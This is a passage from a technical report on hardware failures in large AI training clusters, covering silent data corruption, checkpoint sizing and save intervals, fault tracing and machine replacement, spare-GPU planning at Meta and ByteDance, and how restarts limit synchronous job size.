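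*Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a faster method. When a step's measurements look suspicious, the system immediately repeats the step and compares checksums, which are short fingerprints of each chip's intermediate results. This let Google identify and remove a faulty chip within a few minutes. The system repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed real hardware corruption, or about one training step in 6,700. The other repeats were false alarms, which added less than 0.25% to the number of steps run. The method misses corruption that leaves the measurements looking normal, because it never triggers a repeat.

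ByteDance's detection system, Aegis, checks the calculations themselves. One of its checks uses a property of matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in training. If C = AB, and **1** is a column of ones, then

C**1** = A(B**1**)

Both sides give the row sums of C by different calculations, so a mismatch suggests an error. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ operations, while the check takes only a few times n².

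But rounding also causes mismatches. Ma, Pei and colleagues tried a check of this kind on real faulty machines in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), and it did not detect corruption reliably. Lei and colleagues reduced the rounding error by adding up the results before the GPU converts them to the less precise format used for storage. This requires access to the multiplication code, and *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) notes that most of that code is in closed libraries from the chip vendors. Aegis also checks that the results match for calculations that training software already does twice to save memory.

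Over 35 million GPU-hours, Aegis found 18 incidents of silent data corruption on 13 GPUs and slowed training by 0.86%. Only three of the incidents caused visible training failures. Incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the period to five in the second, as ByteDance removed the faulty GPUs. The manufacturer's diagnostic tests caught only two of eight machines that had corrupted data. But all eight had passed stress tests before joining the cluster, and those tests had already screened out machines whose faults were easier to detect.

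ByteDance's 18 incidents work out to one per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or one every 19 hours on 100,000 GPUs. Three of them caused visible failures, or one per 12 million GPU-hours. Meta counted only problems that interrupted the job, and its 37 interruptions come to one per 1.5 million GPU-hours, about eight times ByteDance's rate of visible failures. Meta's seven bad servers probably explain much of the gap, since each caused about five interruptions on average.

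### What corruption does to a model

Some corruption has visible effects but is hard to tell apart from a software bug. ByteDance once ran a job ten times from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss jumped in six of the runs, at different steps, and stayed normal in the other four. A bug in the code would usually cause a jump at the same step each time. In another case that Zheng and colleagues describe, a wrong count made the program crash later with an error about mismatched data sizes, which pointed to code that was correct. Engineers can spend weeks looking for a software bug in such cases. A NaN does not prove that hardware is at fault. Of the four NaN incidents that Wan and colleagues traced in one month of large jobs, three came from infrastructure and one from users' code.

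Other corruption hardly affects the loss. Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests for corruption, and trained the same models on them and on healthy machines. When they trained from scratch, the loss was nearly identical on both, but the parameters gradually drifted apart. On the worst machine, the error in one step's gradients reached 5.1% of the size of the true gradients.

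They also fine-tuned an existing 7-billion-parameter model on sets of exam-style questions. Most of the models from the faulty machines did about as well as those from healthy machines. On one faulty machine, however, the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning, and the model scored 0% on a test where the healthy machine's model scored 91%. On two others, the loss jumped midway, but the models recovered with further training. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, which also used real faulty hardware, found that the harm depended strongly on how stable the training was, and that NaNs occurred during training of larger models.

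Ma and colleagues trained each model entirely on one faulty machine. In a large job, the all-reduce would average that machine's gradients with those of many healthy ones, so their experiments probably exaggerate the effect of small errors. But their runs were much shorter than a frontier training run, so errors had less time to build up.

Other researchers introduce errors deliberately, to control where and how often they occur. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped single bits in the matrix multiplications of models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect. Nearly all the harm came from errors in the backward pass, which go directly into the parameter updates. When they introduced a fault about once every 100 steps, the smallest model's loss after 10,000 steps was 3.61, compared with 3.50 without faults. That was equivalent to losing 3,000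 to 4,000 steps of training. Monitoring for suspicious steps slowed training by about 1%, and repeating those steps brought the loss back to 3.50. In a shorter experiment with errors once every 1,000 steps, the loss did not rise.

Errors in the forward pass can also do lasting harm. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that the worst were in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine which other words the model takes into account at each point. These errors barely moved the loss at first but caused the largest increase by the end of training. In a test with errors in both passes on a model with about 1 billion parameters, an alarm for sudden jumps in the loss prevented almost none of the damage from small errors. Targeted checks prevented nearly all of it and added 1.65% to the running time, or 6.76% on a second model with about 600 million parameters. But Xia and colleagues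 introduced errors 813 times in about 800 steps, far more often than errors occurred in any production run described here.

Hardware simulations suggest that real errors are also more varied than single flipped bits. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the individual logic gates of a modern GPU and found that single-bit flips were a minority of the resulting errors. Tyagi and colleagues took error patterns from simulated faults in Nvidia's H100 design and injected them into 7,664 training runs. Training tolerated rare faults, but faults in some circuits and number formats made it fail even at moderate rates.

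None of these studies names a released model that silent corruption damaged. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because the loss can look normal and the surest check would be to repeat the training on healthy hardware. The experiments suggest that rare errors early in training mostly lead to different parameters that work about as well. An error near the end of fine-tuning is more dangerous, since little training remains to repair it. Before release, a developer would notice a model that scored 0% but could easily miss a small loss of accuracy, because changing the order of the training data alone moved accuracy by 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points in Ma and colleagues' tests.

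## Checkpointing and what it costs

The share of training time lost to saving checkpoints and repeating work after failures depends mostly on how long the chips wait for each save. For a run like Llama 3's, it is about 2% if the chips wait for a write to fast shared storage, and less than 1% if they wait only for a copy to memory. If they wait two minutes for each save, it rises to about 15%.

### What a checkpoint holds

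Most of a checkpoint is optimizer state. Developers commonly train with an optimizer called Adam, which keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, count 14 bytes per parameter:

- 2 bytes for the 16-bit copy of the parameter that the chips calculate with
- 4 bytes for a more precise 32-bit copy, which receives the updates
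- 8 bytes for the two averages

A checkpoint of the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, takes up 5.67 terabytes at 14 bytes per parameter. Hugging Face's estimate of 6.48 terabytes for the same model also includes the gradients, which a checkpoint can leave out because the chips recompute them at every step. Epoch AI counts only 12 bytes per parameter, or 4.86 terabytes, because it omits the 16-bit copy, which the chips can recreate by rounding the 32-bit one.

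MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, puts the checkpoint for a model of this size at 5.29 terabytes, or about 13 bytes per parameter. It probably counts in binary gigabytes, which are 7% larger than ordinary ones. In those units, 14 bytes per parameter gives almost exactly the same figure.

The job's position in the training data takes very little space, and Salpekar and colleagues save it at every step, in one file for all GPUs.

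Replicas hold identical parameters and optimizer states, so only one of them needs to write these to storage. Loading moves much more data, because every machine needs its part of the state. *Teaching The Old Dog New Tricks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes five kinds of ByteDance training job, on roughly 4,000 to 20,000 GPUs, with checkpoints of 1 to 10 terabytes. The average machine wrote 1 to 14 gigabytes per save but read 350 to 1,130 gigabytes when the job started.

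### How often to save

Let c be the time training stops for each save, t the training time between saves, and M the mean time between interruptions. Saving costs c for every t of training, or a share of c/t. Interruptions add t/2 of repeated work on average, once in every M. Together:

loss = c/t + t/(2M)

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The loss is smallest where its slope is zero:

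−c/t² + 1/(2M) = 0, so t = √(2cM)

At this interval the two losses are equal, and they total √(2c/M). John Young published the formula in 1974, and John Daly later refined it.

Epoch AI applied it to Llama 3's largest run. Meta's storage could sustain 2 terabytes per second, so writing 4.86 terabytes takes 2.43 seconds. At one interruption per 50,000 GPU-hours, 16,384 GPUs stop every 3.05 hours, or 10,986 seconds. This gives

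t = √(2 × 2.43 × 10,986) = 231 seconds, or just under 4 minutes

loss = √(2 × 2.43 / 10,986) = 2.1%

These are modelled values, and Meta may have used a different interval. Saving every 231 seconds for 54 days would produce about 20,000 checkpoints. Keeping them all would take 98 petabytes, about two-fifths of the storage system's capacity, so a developer who saves this frequently has to delete most of them.

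The loss changes little near the best interval. Doubling the interval to about eight minutes raises the loss only to 2.6%, while saving every half hour raises it to 8.3%.

MLCommons suggests a simpler rule of saving 20 times per expected failure. On 16,000 chips, that means a save every 9.3 minutes, and each save can take at most 28 seconds if saving is to use no more than 5% of the time. On 100,000 chips, the interval shrinks to 1.5 minutes and the limit on each save to 4.4 seconds. The rule ignores how long a save takes, so it agrees with the formula only when c = M/800, or about 14 seconds on Llama 3's cluster. MLCommons says the failure rate grows exponentially with the number of chips, but its own figures correctly show the rate growing in proportion to that number.

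### When the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that interruptions are rare compared with saves. If the interval is close to M or longer, the same stretch of training may fail several times before the job completes it. Epoch AI also derives a general version. The expected time to complete t of work without an interruption is M(e^(t/M) − 1), so

loss = (e^(t/M) − 1)/(t/M) + c/t − 1

Here the loss is the extra time as a share of useful training time. For Llama 3, the result is still 2.1%. But when t = M, repeated work adds 72% to the useful training time, compared with 50% under the simple formula. When t = 2M, it adds 219%, compared with 100%.

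The next table applies the general version to two clusters, assuming one interruption per 50,000 GPU-hours on both.

| Time training stops per save | Best interval, 16,384 GPUs | Loss | Best interval, 100,000 GPUs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 33 seconds | 0.3% | 13 seconds | 0.7% |
| 2.43 seconds | 3.8 minutes | 2.1% | 1.5 minutes | 5.2% |
| 30 seconds | 13 minutes | 7.5% | 5.2 minutes | 19% |
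| 2 minutes | 26 minutes | 15% | 9.8 minutes | 39% |

An interval of 13 seconds is shorter than a typical training step. The model changes only once per step, so in practice the job would save at every step.

Both versions leave out restart time. If each restart takes R, it adds about R/M to the loss. This added loss does not depend on how often the job saves, so it hardly changes the best interval, but it can be large. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 3's 128 replicas would need about five minutes to read the checkpoint back from storage. With a failure every three hours, that adds a loss of 2.8%, more than saves and repeated work combined. Meta reported only that effective training time was above 90%, so the total loss could be several times the modelled 2.1%.

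### Copies in shared storage

Training runs traditionally save checkpoints to storage shared by the whole cluster. In the simplest design, called a blocking save, every GPU waits until the save is complete. Wan and colleagues measured waits of 7 to 13 seconds for blocking saves of models with 70 billion and 256 billion parameters.

With slow storage, developers have to save rarely. *Gemini*, a 2023 paper from Rice University and Amazon that has nothing to do with Google's models of the same name, gives two examples. The developers of BLOOM, an open language model, saved every three hours. For Megatron-Turing NLG, a model with 530 billion parameters, one save would take 42 minutes over a connection of 20 gigabits per second. If saves ran back to back, a failure would waste 105 minutes on average:

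- 42 minutes because a checkpoint is useless until the whole of it has arrived, so the job has to go back to the previous one
- 21 minutes for half an interval of repeated work
- 42 minutes to read the checkpoint back

The first of these delays remains even if training continues during the save.

In the ByteDance jobs that Chen and colleagues studied, a save took 26 to 129 seconds. The jobs saved every 200 to 500 steps, which works out to every 28 minutes to two hours. If all GPUs had waited for each save to finish, training would have taken 0.8 to 4.5% longer, but most of the writing overlapped with training. At one interruption per 50,000 GPU-hours, a job on 10,000 GPUs that saved every two hours and kept no other copies would lose almost an hour of work every five hours.

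Copies in shared storage survive the loss of a training machine or a whole rack, but they depend on the storage service. ByteDance recorded 1,104 errors from its service in three months. Machines that write their checkpoints at the same time can also congest the network with bursts of traffic, causing timeouts and repeated transfers that eventually stall the GPUs (Meta, 2026). Meta fixed this by adjusting the number of parallel transfers according to congestion, but it still lists checkpointing without stalls "at even higher scale" as future work.

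Commercial storage is also slow relative to the largest clusters. The top checkpoint result in a 2026 benchmark round was 877 binary gigabytes per second, according to StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0*. At that speed, the 15-terabyte checkpoint that MLCommons assumes for a model with about a trillion parameters takes 16 seconds to transfer, but the 20-saves rule allows only 4.4 seconds on 100,000 chips. Developers can get more speed by buying more storage. Meta used 7,500 storage servers to reach 2 terabytes per second for Llama 3.

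Developers that save checkpoints to faster storage also keep some in shared storage, because they may need older ones. If nobody notices corrupted parameters for several hours, the latest checkpoint contains them too. ByteDance regularly loads recent checkpoints on separate machines to test the model, and can restart training from an earlier one if the results are bad. Old checkpoints may also help show an outsider what a developer trained.

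### Copies in the server's own memory

GPUs can resume training sooner if they first copy their state to their own server's main memory, and the server then writes it to storage in the background. Each GPU training Llama 3 had at most 4 gigabytes to save. ByteDance's test servers move data between GPUs and main memory at 30 gigabytes per second. At that speed, the copy would take 0.13 seconds, compared with 2.43 seconds for the write to storage. With c at 0.13 seconds, the formula gives a save every 54 seconds and a loss of 0.5%.

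Main memory usually has room for the checkpoint. *Gemini* lists an Nvidia server with 640 gigabytes of GPU memory and 2 terabytes of main memory. But the background write limits how often a complete checkpoint reaches storage, because each write has to finish before the next can start.

The copy in memory survives a software crash, since the job can restart on the same server and read it back, but it is lost if the server fails. Each server holds a different part of the state, and all parts must come from the same step, so losing one server's part can make the whole checkpoint useless.

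Some operators save checkpoints to a solid-state drive inside each server, which takes one to two seconds according to *Deep Dive Into Checkpointing* (2026), a presentation from the storage industry association SNIA. They still need copies elsewhere, and if a server is down, the job has to return to an earlier checkpoint.

Meta assumes in its planning model that training stops for only 50 milliseconds per save. Quirk and colleagues combine this pause with an interval of 250 seconds between saves. If all 1,024 racks in their configuration worked on one job, it would fail about every 31 minutes. The formula would then give an interval of 14 seconds, which in practice means saving at every step, since a step takes 20 seconds. Saving every 250 seconds would lose almost 7% of the time to repeated work, while saving at every step would bring the total loss, including pauses, below 1%.

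An interval of 250 seconds would be about right if each save took 17 seconds. The 50 milliseconds may therefore be only the pause in training, while the rest of the save continues in the background and prevents another from starting. In this model, each failure wastes about two minutes on repeating work done since the last save and seven minutes on detection and restart, so the interval is not the largest source of lost time.

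### Copies in other machines' memory

*Gemini* introduced a method for large models by which a checkpoint held in memory can survive the loss of its server. Each server keeps its own state in main memory and sends a copy to at least one other server. After a failure, the job restores the checkpoint from the server's own memory if possible, then from another server's memory, and from shared storage only if the copies in memory are gone.

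The network between training servers is much faster than the connection to storage, but it also carries training traffic. Gemini therefore sends checkpoint copies in small pieces during gaps in that traffic. In tests on Amazon's cloud, it saved a checkpoint at every step without slowing training.

ByteDance uses a similar method in production. In tests on 2,048 to 16,384 GPUs, Wan and colleagues found that saving a checkpoint at every step paused training for 0.01 to 0.04 seconds each time and reduced its speed by less than 0.9%. On the same machines, Gemini's method reduced training speed by about 4% for a model with 256 billion parameters and by almost 30% for one with 70 billion. How much the copying slows training seems to depend on the model and the hardware.

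In ByteDance's system, each GPU also sends its backup to a GPU outside its own pipeline, tensor and data-parallel groups. When engineers can't quickly tell which machine is at fault, the system removes a whole group of machines that work closely together, such as those running all the stages of one pipeline. If a server's backup were in the same group, the system would remove both copies at once.

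In TierCheck, Han and colleagues instead put the backup on a neighboring server in the same rack, where the connection is fast, and accept that a rack failure destroys both copies. Between full checkpoints, the system saves only compressed updates. After a failure, it loads the last full checkpoint and applies the updates in order. In tests on only 16 GPUs, it recovered from single-server failures 1.8 to 3.5 times as fast as existing systems.

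Placing both copies in one rack looks riskier on the newest clusters. Under Meta's planning assumptions, a job on 100,000 GPUs would lose a whole rack about every seven hours, and each time it would have to restore from shared storage.

The interval formula also applies to each kind of copy separately, with M as the time between failures that only that copy can repair. Most failures leave a copy in memory intact, so M is much longer for shared storage. Saving there every half hour can therefore be reasonable even if the job saves to memory every few seconds.

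Salpekar and colleagues rely on this difference. Their system writes a full checkpoint to storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, and uses it only to restart the whole job. When a single replica fails, its replacement machines fetch the latest state from a healthy replica's main memory over the ordinary network, so the transfer doesn't compete with training traffic between GPUs. With one failure every 18 minutes, a job that restarted from the stored checkpoint each time would spend nearly twice as long repeating work as making progress.

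Some jobs have no second copy of their state to use this way. If a developer splits the optimizer state across all GPUs to save memory, each part exists only once, so the job has to make backup copies. Epoch AI calculates that each Llama 3 GPU could send its 4 gigabytes to four other GPUs in 0.32 seconds, assuming those GPUs have enough free memory and training isn't using the network.

### How many copies are enough

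A job loses a part of its state only if every machine that holds a copy fails before the job can replace one of them. Epoch AI estimates the expected number of such losses in a run as

F = (T/s) × (N/k) × (λs)^k

where T is the length of the run, s the time for one step, N the number of GPUs, k the number of copies and λ the failure rate. The first factor is the number of steps and the second is the number of groups that hold the same data. The third is the chance that all members of a group fail during the same step.

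Epoch AI's example has 1,000 GPUs, a 60-day run, 10-second steps and one failure per 8,000 hours. With these values, the formula gives one loss in 32,000 runs with two copies and one in about 140 billion runs with three. Epoch AI published 533 and 2.3 billion runs, which are both too low by a factor of 60, probably because it mixed up minutes and seconds.

The example optimistically assumes that the job replaces a lost copy within one step. If replacement takes seven minutes, as in Meta's planning model, and the job has 100,000 GPUs, the same formula gives a loss in about one run in eight with two copies and about one in 780,000 with three. Such a loss would not end the training run if the developer also keeps checkpoints in shared storage, but the job would have to repeat more work.

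The risk of losing data also depends on which servers back each other up. If servers back each other up in fixed pairs, 100 servers form 50 pairs whose joint failure would destroy data. If each server instead sends its copy to the next one in a ring, there are 100 such pairs, so a loss is twice as likely.

The formula's most important assumption is that machines fail independently. At the rack failure rate Meta assumes, a job on 1,000 GPUs (about 14 racks) would have two rack failures in 60 days. If both copies of the state are in the same rack, each of these failures destroys both. Moving one copy to another rack therefore protects the job far better than adding a third copy to the same rack.

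## Finding the fault, replacing the machine and restarting

When a GPU fails in a synchronous job on about 100,000 GPUs, the others may wait ten minutes before they resume training. In that time, the operator finds the faulty machine, replaces it rather than repairing the GPU, and restarts the job. Keeping spare machines shortens the wait but leaves expensive chips idle.

### Noticing the fault

A crash usually produces an error message, and ByteDance detects a crash in about a minute, according to Wan and colleagues. A job that hangs produces no message, and the timeout that ends the wait ranges from ten minutes to an hour, depending on the software and its settings. On 9,600 GPUs, a 30-minute wait wastes 4,800 GPU-hours.

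ByteRobust, the system that manages ByteDance's training jobs, checks the machines directly instead of relying on the timer. A small program on each server looks for operating-system faults every 2 seconds, GPU faults every 10 seconds and network faults every 30 seconds. If a GPU has disappeared or a disk has failed, ByteRobust stops the job and removes the server immediately. Network links and switches often recover by themselves, so ByteRobust removes a server for a network fault only after repeated alerts, such as two within five minutes.

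ByteRobust also monitors the training itself. A fivefold jump in the loss, or ten minutes without traffic between GPUs, triggers an investigation even if every machine looks healthy.

### Tracing a hang to one server

In a hung job, thousands of GPUs look stuck, but nearly all of them are only waiting for another GPU. Salpekar and colleagues built a tool that works out which GPU the others are waiting for. Every 5 to 20 seconds it collects records of each GPU's collective operations, the exchanges such as the all-reduce in which a group of GPUs takes part together. If the job hangs, the tool draws two "wait-for" graphs:

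1. In a graph of operations, an arrow leads from each operation to any other that has to finish before it. Following the arrows to their end leads to the operations that are blocking the whole job.
2. For each blocking operation, a graph of its GPUs shows which ones never joined and which joined but made no progress. The GPUs at the end of these arrows are the suspects.

Suppose an all-reduce across all replicas stalls because one replica has not finished its backward pass. That replica's pipeline is waiting for its fifth stage, which is waiting for a GPU that never joined a calculation. Following the graphs from the stalled all-reduce leads to the server with that GPU.

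If the job is slow but still running, the tool adds up the time each GPU spends in collective operations. The slow GPU has the lowest total, because it arrives last and the others wait for it. A full analysis takes less than five seconds, even on 32,000 GPUs, and does not slow training.

To test the tool, Meta caused about 1,500 faults in dozens of jobs, each running on hundreds of GPUs. The tool identified the right server for 97.8% of the faults. For the other 33 or so, it produced a short list that included the right server, usually because it could not distinguish a fault in the sender of a message from one in the receiver. Every fault in the test made the job hang, so the result does not apply to silent data corruption. Faults in a job on 100,000 GPUs may also be harder to trace than deliberate ones in much smaller jobs.

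### Removing a whole group of suspects

ByteDance often does not try to find the exact machine before it restarts a job. Its engineers once took more than an hour and a half to diagnose a single hang by hand, with the whole job stopped. ByteRobust now starts with the quickest remedies:

- If a check points to a particular machine, it removes that machine. This resolved 32.5% of failures in 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs.
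- If the cause is unclear, it stops the job and tests the GPUs and network. If they pass, it restarts on the same machines.
- If training fails again, it undoes recent changes to the code, which resolved 9.2% of failures.
- If that doesn't help either, it repeats part of the training on small groups of machines. Only 1.2% of failures needed this.

The last method can find one faulty machine among many with two rounds of tests. For example, suppose 24 machines are numbered 0 to 23. In one round, they train in six groups of four consecutive machines, and the group with machines 12 to 15 fails. In the other, ByteRobust groups them by the remainder after dividing their number by six, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 is in both failing groups. The method assumes a single faulty machine, which in ByteDance's experience is typical of silent data corruption. The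 fault must also appear in both rounds.

When training hangs, ByteRobust compares the machines' stack traces, which list the functions a program is currently running. Healthy machines usually have identical traces. In one example with 16 machines, 12 had finished the backward pass and were waiting to combine their gradients, while the other four were stuck at different points. Those four formed one pipeline, so the system removed all of them. When training slows down, ByteRobust repeats the comparison five times, ten seconds apart, and removes the group with the most unusual traces.

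This removes many healthy machines. In a job on 9,600 GPUs, a pipeline group has eight servers, of which usually only one or two are faulty, so the job loses six or seven healthy servers, or up to 56 GPUs. But a hang of an hour and a half would waste 14,400 GPU-hours across the job, and 56 GPUs would have to sit idle for almost 11 days to match that. In one case, ByteRobust removed six machines and training continued on replacements. Engineers then needed several days of stress tests to find the two with defective GPU cores.

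With ByteRobust, a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs reached an effective training time of up to 97%. The remaining 3% comes to about 65 hours. Wan and colleagues list 175 incidents, including deliberate restarts, so the average incident took roughly 22 minutes, or less if the list is incomplete. Removing single machines after clear errors resolved 128 of the incidents, and removing whole groups of machines resolved 15. If each of those 15 would otherwise have taken an hour and a half to diagnose, removing the groups saved about 22 hours, or 1% of the run.

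The full effect of ByteRobust is hard to judge because there was no comparable job without it. Meta had a similar result on a cluster more than three times as large, losing 3 to 5% of the time in its job on 32,000 GPUs. Some faults also remained slow to resolve. Jobs with NaN values took 71 minutes on average to fix and restart, and up to two hours.

### Getting a replacement

The simplest way to replace a machine is to stop the job, return all its GPUs to the cluster's scheduler and request a full set again. At Meta this takes up to five minutes. Replacement is much faster with a few machines on standby, because the job keeps its healthy machines and takes only the replacements it needs.

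ByteDance's standby machines test their hardware and install the training software in advance, then go into a low-power sleep. In simulated failures on a separate test cluster of 16,384 less powerful GPUs, using standbys made this stage up to 10.9 times as fast as requesting every machine again.

Many restarts don't require new machines. When engineers only want to change the training code, ByteRobust replaces the code and leaves the rest of the software running, which Wan and colleagues call a hot update. This cut the wait from 768 to 65 seconds on the test cluster and from 454 to 46 seconds on 2,048 GPUs, so the time saved grows with the size of the job. Changes that aren't urgent wait for the next failure, when the job has to stop anyway, or for 24 hours if nothing fails.

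### Reconnecting, loading and the first step

Once all the machines are in place, the GPUs have to set up their connections again. At Meta this took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000, so a cluster six times as large needed almost 12 times as long. Salpekar and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat such large experiments, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Those times already reflect a lot of optimization. *MegaScale* (2024), an earlier paper on ByteDance's training system, reports that standard software took 1,047 seconds to connect 2,048 GPUs, partly because every GPU had to wait for all the others each time a small group connected. After engineers removed most of these waits and fixed another bottleneck, connecting took less than 5 seconds on 2,048 GPUs and less than 30 seconds on more than 10,000.

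New bottlenecks appear on larger clusters. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes how Meta removed a 100-second delay that its software had used to stagger connections at that scale. Meta also connects all GPUs once and then derives the smaller groups from those connections, instead of connecting each group from scratch. Its software creates the initial group up to 11 times as fast as Nvidia's standard version.

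The job then loads its checkpoint. Meta found that the combined time to load the checkpoint, start the training software and check the machines hardly grew with cluster size.

The first training step can take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step, because the GPUs have to compile code, fetch the first batches of data and prepare to save checkpoints.

*TrainMover* (Lao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a breakdown for a smaller job on 8,192 GPUs at a large cloud provider. The next table compares this breakdown with Meta's measurements.

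| Stage | 8,192 GPUs | About 98,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the job and clean up | 0.5 min | Not given |
| Get replacement machines | 1.5 min | Up to 5 min without standbys |
| Connect the GPUs | 1.1 min | About 3.3 min |
| Load the checkpoint | 1.6 min | Little change with scale |
| Prepare the GPUs and run the first step | 1.8 min | Several minutes |
| Total | 6.5 min | Up to 10 min |

Meta's ten-minute total probably assumes standby machines. Without them, getting and connecting replacements could take more than eight minutes, which would leave too little time for the other steps. The total for 8,192 GPUs excludes the time needed to find the fault.

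An ordinary standby shortens only the wait for a machine. TrainMover, from researchers at Harvard and Alibaba, also prepares the standby for its first step. While the main job trains, the standby compiles its code and sets up its memory by running practice steps, with recorded messages replacing live ones from the other GPUs. TrainMover also does as much of the network setup as possible in advance, so after a failure the other machines change only their connections to the new one. Many machines in a training job do nearly identical work, so one standby can replace any of them.

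In tests on 1,024 GPUs, training stopped for about 20 seconds, assuming the operator had already found the faulty machine. If that time held at 100,000 GPUs, finding the fault would become the longest part of many interruptions. All the GPUs still have to stop and return to a checkpoint, unlike in designs that let healthy replicas continue.

### How many spares to keep

ByteDance uses its records to estimate the chance that a machine fails on a given day. It assumes that machines fail independently, so the number of failures per day follows a binomial distribution, and it keeps enough standby machines to cover the failures on 99% of days. A job with 1,024 machines needs four standbys, or 0.4% of its machines. That number, together with the numbers for smaller jobs, implies about 1.2 machine failures a day at 1,024 machines. If a network switch fails and takes out 32 machines, four standbys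 are too few, and the job has to wait for more.

Other operators keep many more spares. Alibaba reserves 6% of its GPUs, according to Lao and colleagues, and Meta's planners favor a design in which 12.5% are spares. Quirk and colleagues modelled a cluster of 73,728 GPUs in 1,024 racks, divided into four zones, each with its own spares. At the failure rates they assume for trays and racks, the cluster has about 47 failures a day. Each repair takes 24 hours, so the spares have to cover a full day of failures.

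Meta can keep spare racks, spare GPUs inside each rack, or both. Without spare GPUs in the rack, one failed tray of two GPUs takes all 72 of the rack's GPUs out of the job. At the assumed rates, about 11 of the 256 racks in a zone would be out on average. Meta would need 22 spare racks per zone, twice that number, to cover days when more racks than usual are out.

With eight spare GPUs in each rack, four trays can fail before the rack has to leave the job. Nearly all the racks that still drop out do so because of a fault in the rack itself. On average, less than one rack per zone is out, and four spare racks are enough.

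Quirk and colleagues compared six options, including smaller groups that need fewer spares. They judged each by its cluster effective training time, the share of all GPU time, including that of spares, spent on productive work, and by its goodput:

goodput = number of GPUs × cluster effective training time × gain from extra power × gain from larger groups

The power term is above 1 if idle spares leave more electricity for the working GPUs. The last term reflects that a model trains faster when more GPUs share the fastest connections. For 64 working GPUs and eight spares per rack, this gives

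73,728 × 0.685 × 1.034 × 1.17 ≈ 61,100

| Working GPUs per group | Spares in each group | GPUs in spare groups | Cluster effective training time | Goodput, in GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0 | 8.6% | 68.8% | 59,821 |
| 64 | 8 | 1.4% | 68.5% | 61,134 |
| 36 | 0 | 4.7% | 68.0% | 56,110 |
| 32 | 4 | 1.0% | 67.8% | 57,330 |
| 18 | 0 | 2.6% | 66.4% | 49,912 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.9% | 66.0% | 50,307 |

The design with 64 working GPUs and eight spares in the rack has about 2% higher goodput than the design with 72 working GPUs and no spares, even though its effective training time is slightly lower. The eight idle GPUs leave more power for the other 64, which can then run 3.4% faster. Without that gain, the 64-GPU design's goodput would be about 59,100, below that of the 72-GPU design. The result may therefore not apply to a cluster whose GPUs can already draw as much power as they can use.

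Smaller groups do badly mainly because they train the model more slowly. They need fewer spares, but each zone has to use a number of groups that fits how the developer splits the model, and the leftover groups can cancel out the reduction in spares.

These results come from a model. Meta's simulator gave results within 1% of the model's, but under the same assumptions, so the match mostly confirms that the mathematics is right.

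In the winning design, interruptions take up more GPU time than spares. Spares account for 12.5% of the GPUs. The job fails about every 35 minutes and loses about nine minutes each time, which uses about another 18% of total GPU time. Cutting the assumed restart time from six minutes to three would raise effective training time by about five percentage points, while the best and worst of the six sparing options differ by less than three.

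### Idle GPUs in Prometheus

Meta appears to use this design in its Prometheus cluster. ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026), a Russian account of a story in The Register, reports that more than 11% of the cluster's GPUs are idle or broken, and that 64 of the 72 GPUs in each group are in use at any time while eight are on standby. Eight out of 72 is 11.1%, so the figure probably describes the design rather than the number of failed chips. At the failure and repair rates in Meta's model, only about 0.4% of GPUs would be awaiting repair at any moment. Nearly all the other idle GPUs would be working chips held in reserve, and an outsider counting chips would have to distinguish them from chips in use.

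Lee and colleagues report more than 85% goodput on Prometheus during Muse Wonder's initial training on large amounts of data, and more than 90% during later reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Both figures are much higher than the modelled 68.5%, but they probably exclude spare GPUs. If spares counted as lost capacity, keeping 11.1% of GPUs on standby would limit goodput to 88.9%. The modelled figure is also based on a somewhat higher failure rate than Meta measured on Prometheus.

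Spares shorten interruptions but don't prevent them. According to ServerNews, Prometheus at first had about 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 GPUs, or one per 190 GPU-hours, and a year later had about 11. Eleven a day would be one per 17,500 GPU-hours, about three times the rate that Lee and colleagues report, so the two sources may count different events. Even so, spares would probably have helped little when the cluster was new, because at 1,000 interruptions a day another would have come before the job could restart.

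### Firmware and planned maintenance

Many fixes for hardware faults are changes to firmware, the software built into a device, and they help only once they reach every affected machine. In *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back*, Vashishtha (2026) describes two-week releases across tens of thousands of machines. Test machines first switch to the new version and back 20 times over four days, because an update that can't be undone could put many servers out of action. The release then goes out region by region, with the largest zones last.

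One of these releases stopped automatically after six days because too many servers were failing to reboot. They were already stuck before the update reached them, and the reboot only exposed the fault. In another case, new firmware lowered each chip's power limit to keep racks within their power budget, which slowed a training benchmark by 5%. The slowdown was intentional, but nobody had told the team that ran the benchmark, and the release was delayed by three days.

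Meta updates its servers in small groups, taking each group out of service in turn and installing all the updates it needs. This keeps most of the cluster available, but machines in the same job may briefly run different versions of low-level software. Meta therefore tests that the versions work together and keeps the job's own software identical on every machine. Larger groups would interrupt training less often but take more GPUs out of use at once.

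## Whether failures cap the size of a training run

Two published estimates of how large a training run can grow before failures take up most of its time differ by a factor of at least 700. Epoch AI concludes that this would happen only at about 70 million GPUs, or 560 million if the job saves its checkpoints in memory. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that a synchronous job at Meta would lose more than half its time to failures at about 100,000 GPUs. The estimates differ because Epoch AI counts the seconds a job needs to save a checkpoint, while Salpekar and colleagues count the ten minutes it needs to restart. At current failure rates, restarts would keep a synchronous job from growing usefully beyond a few hundred thousand GPUs, a much lower limit than saving checkpoints would impose.

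### The limit set by saving

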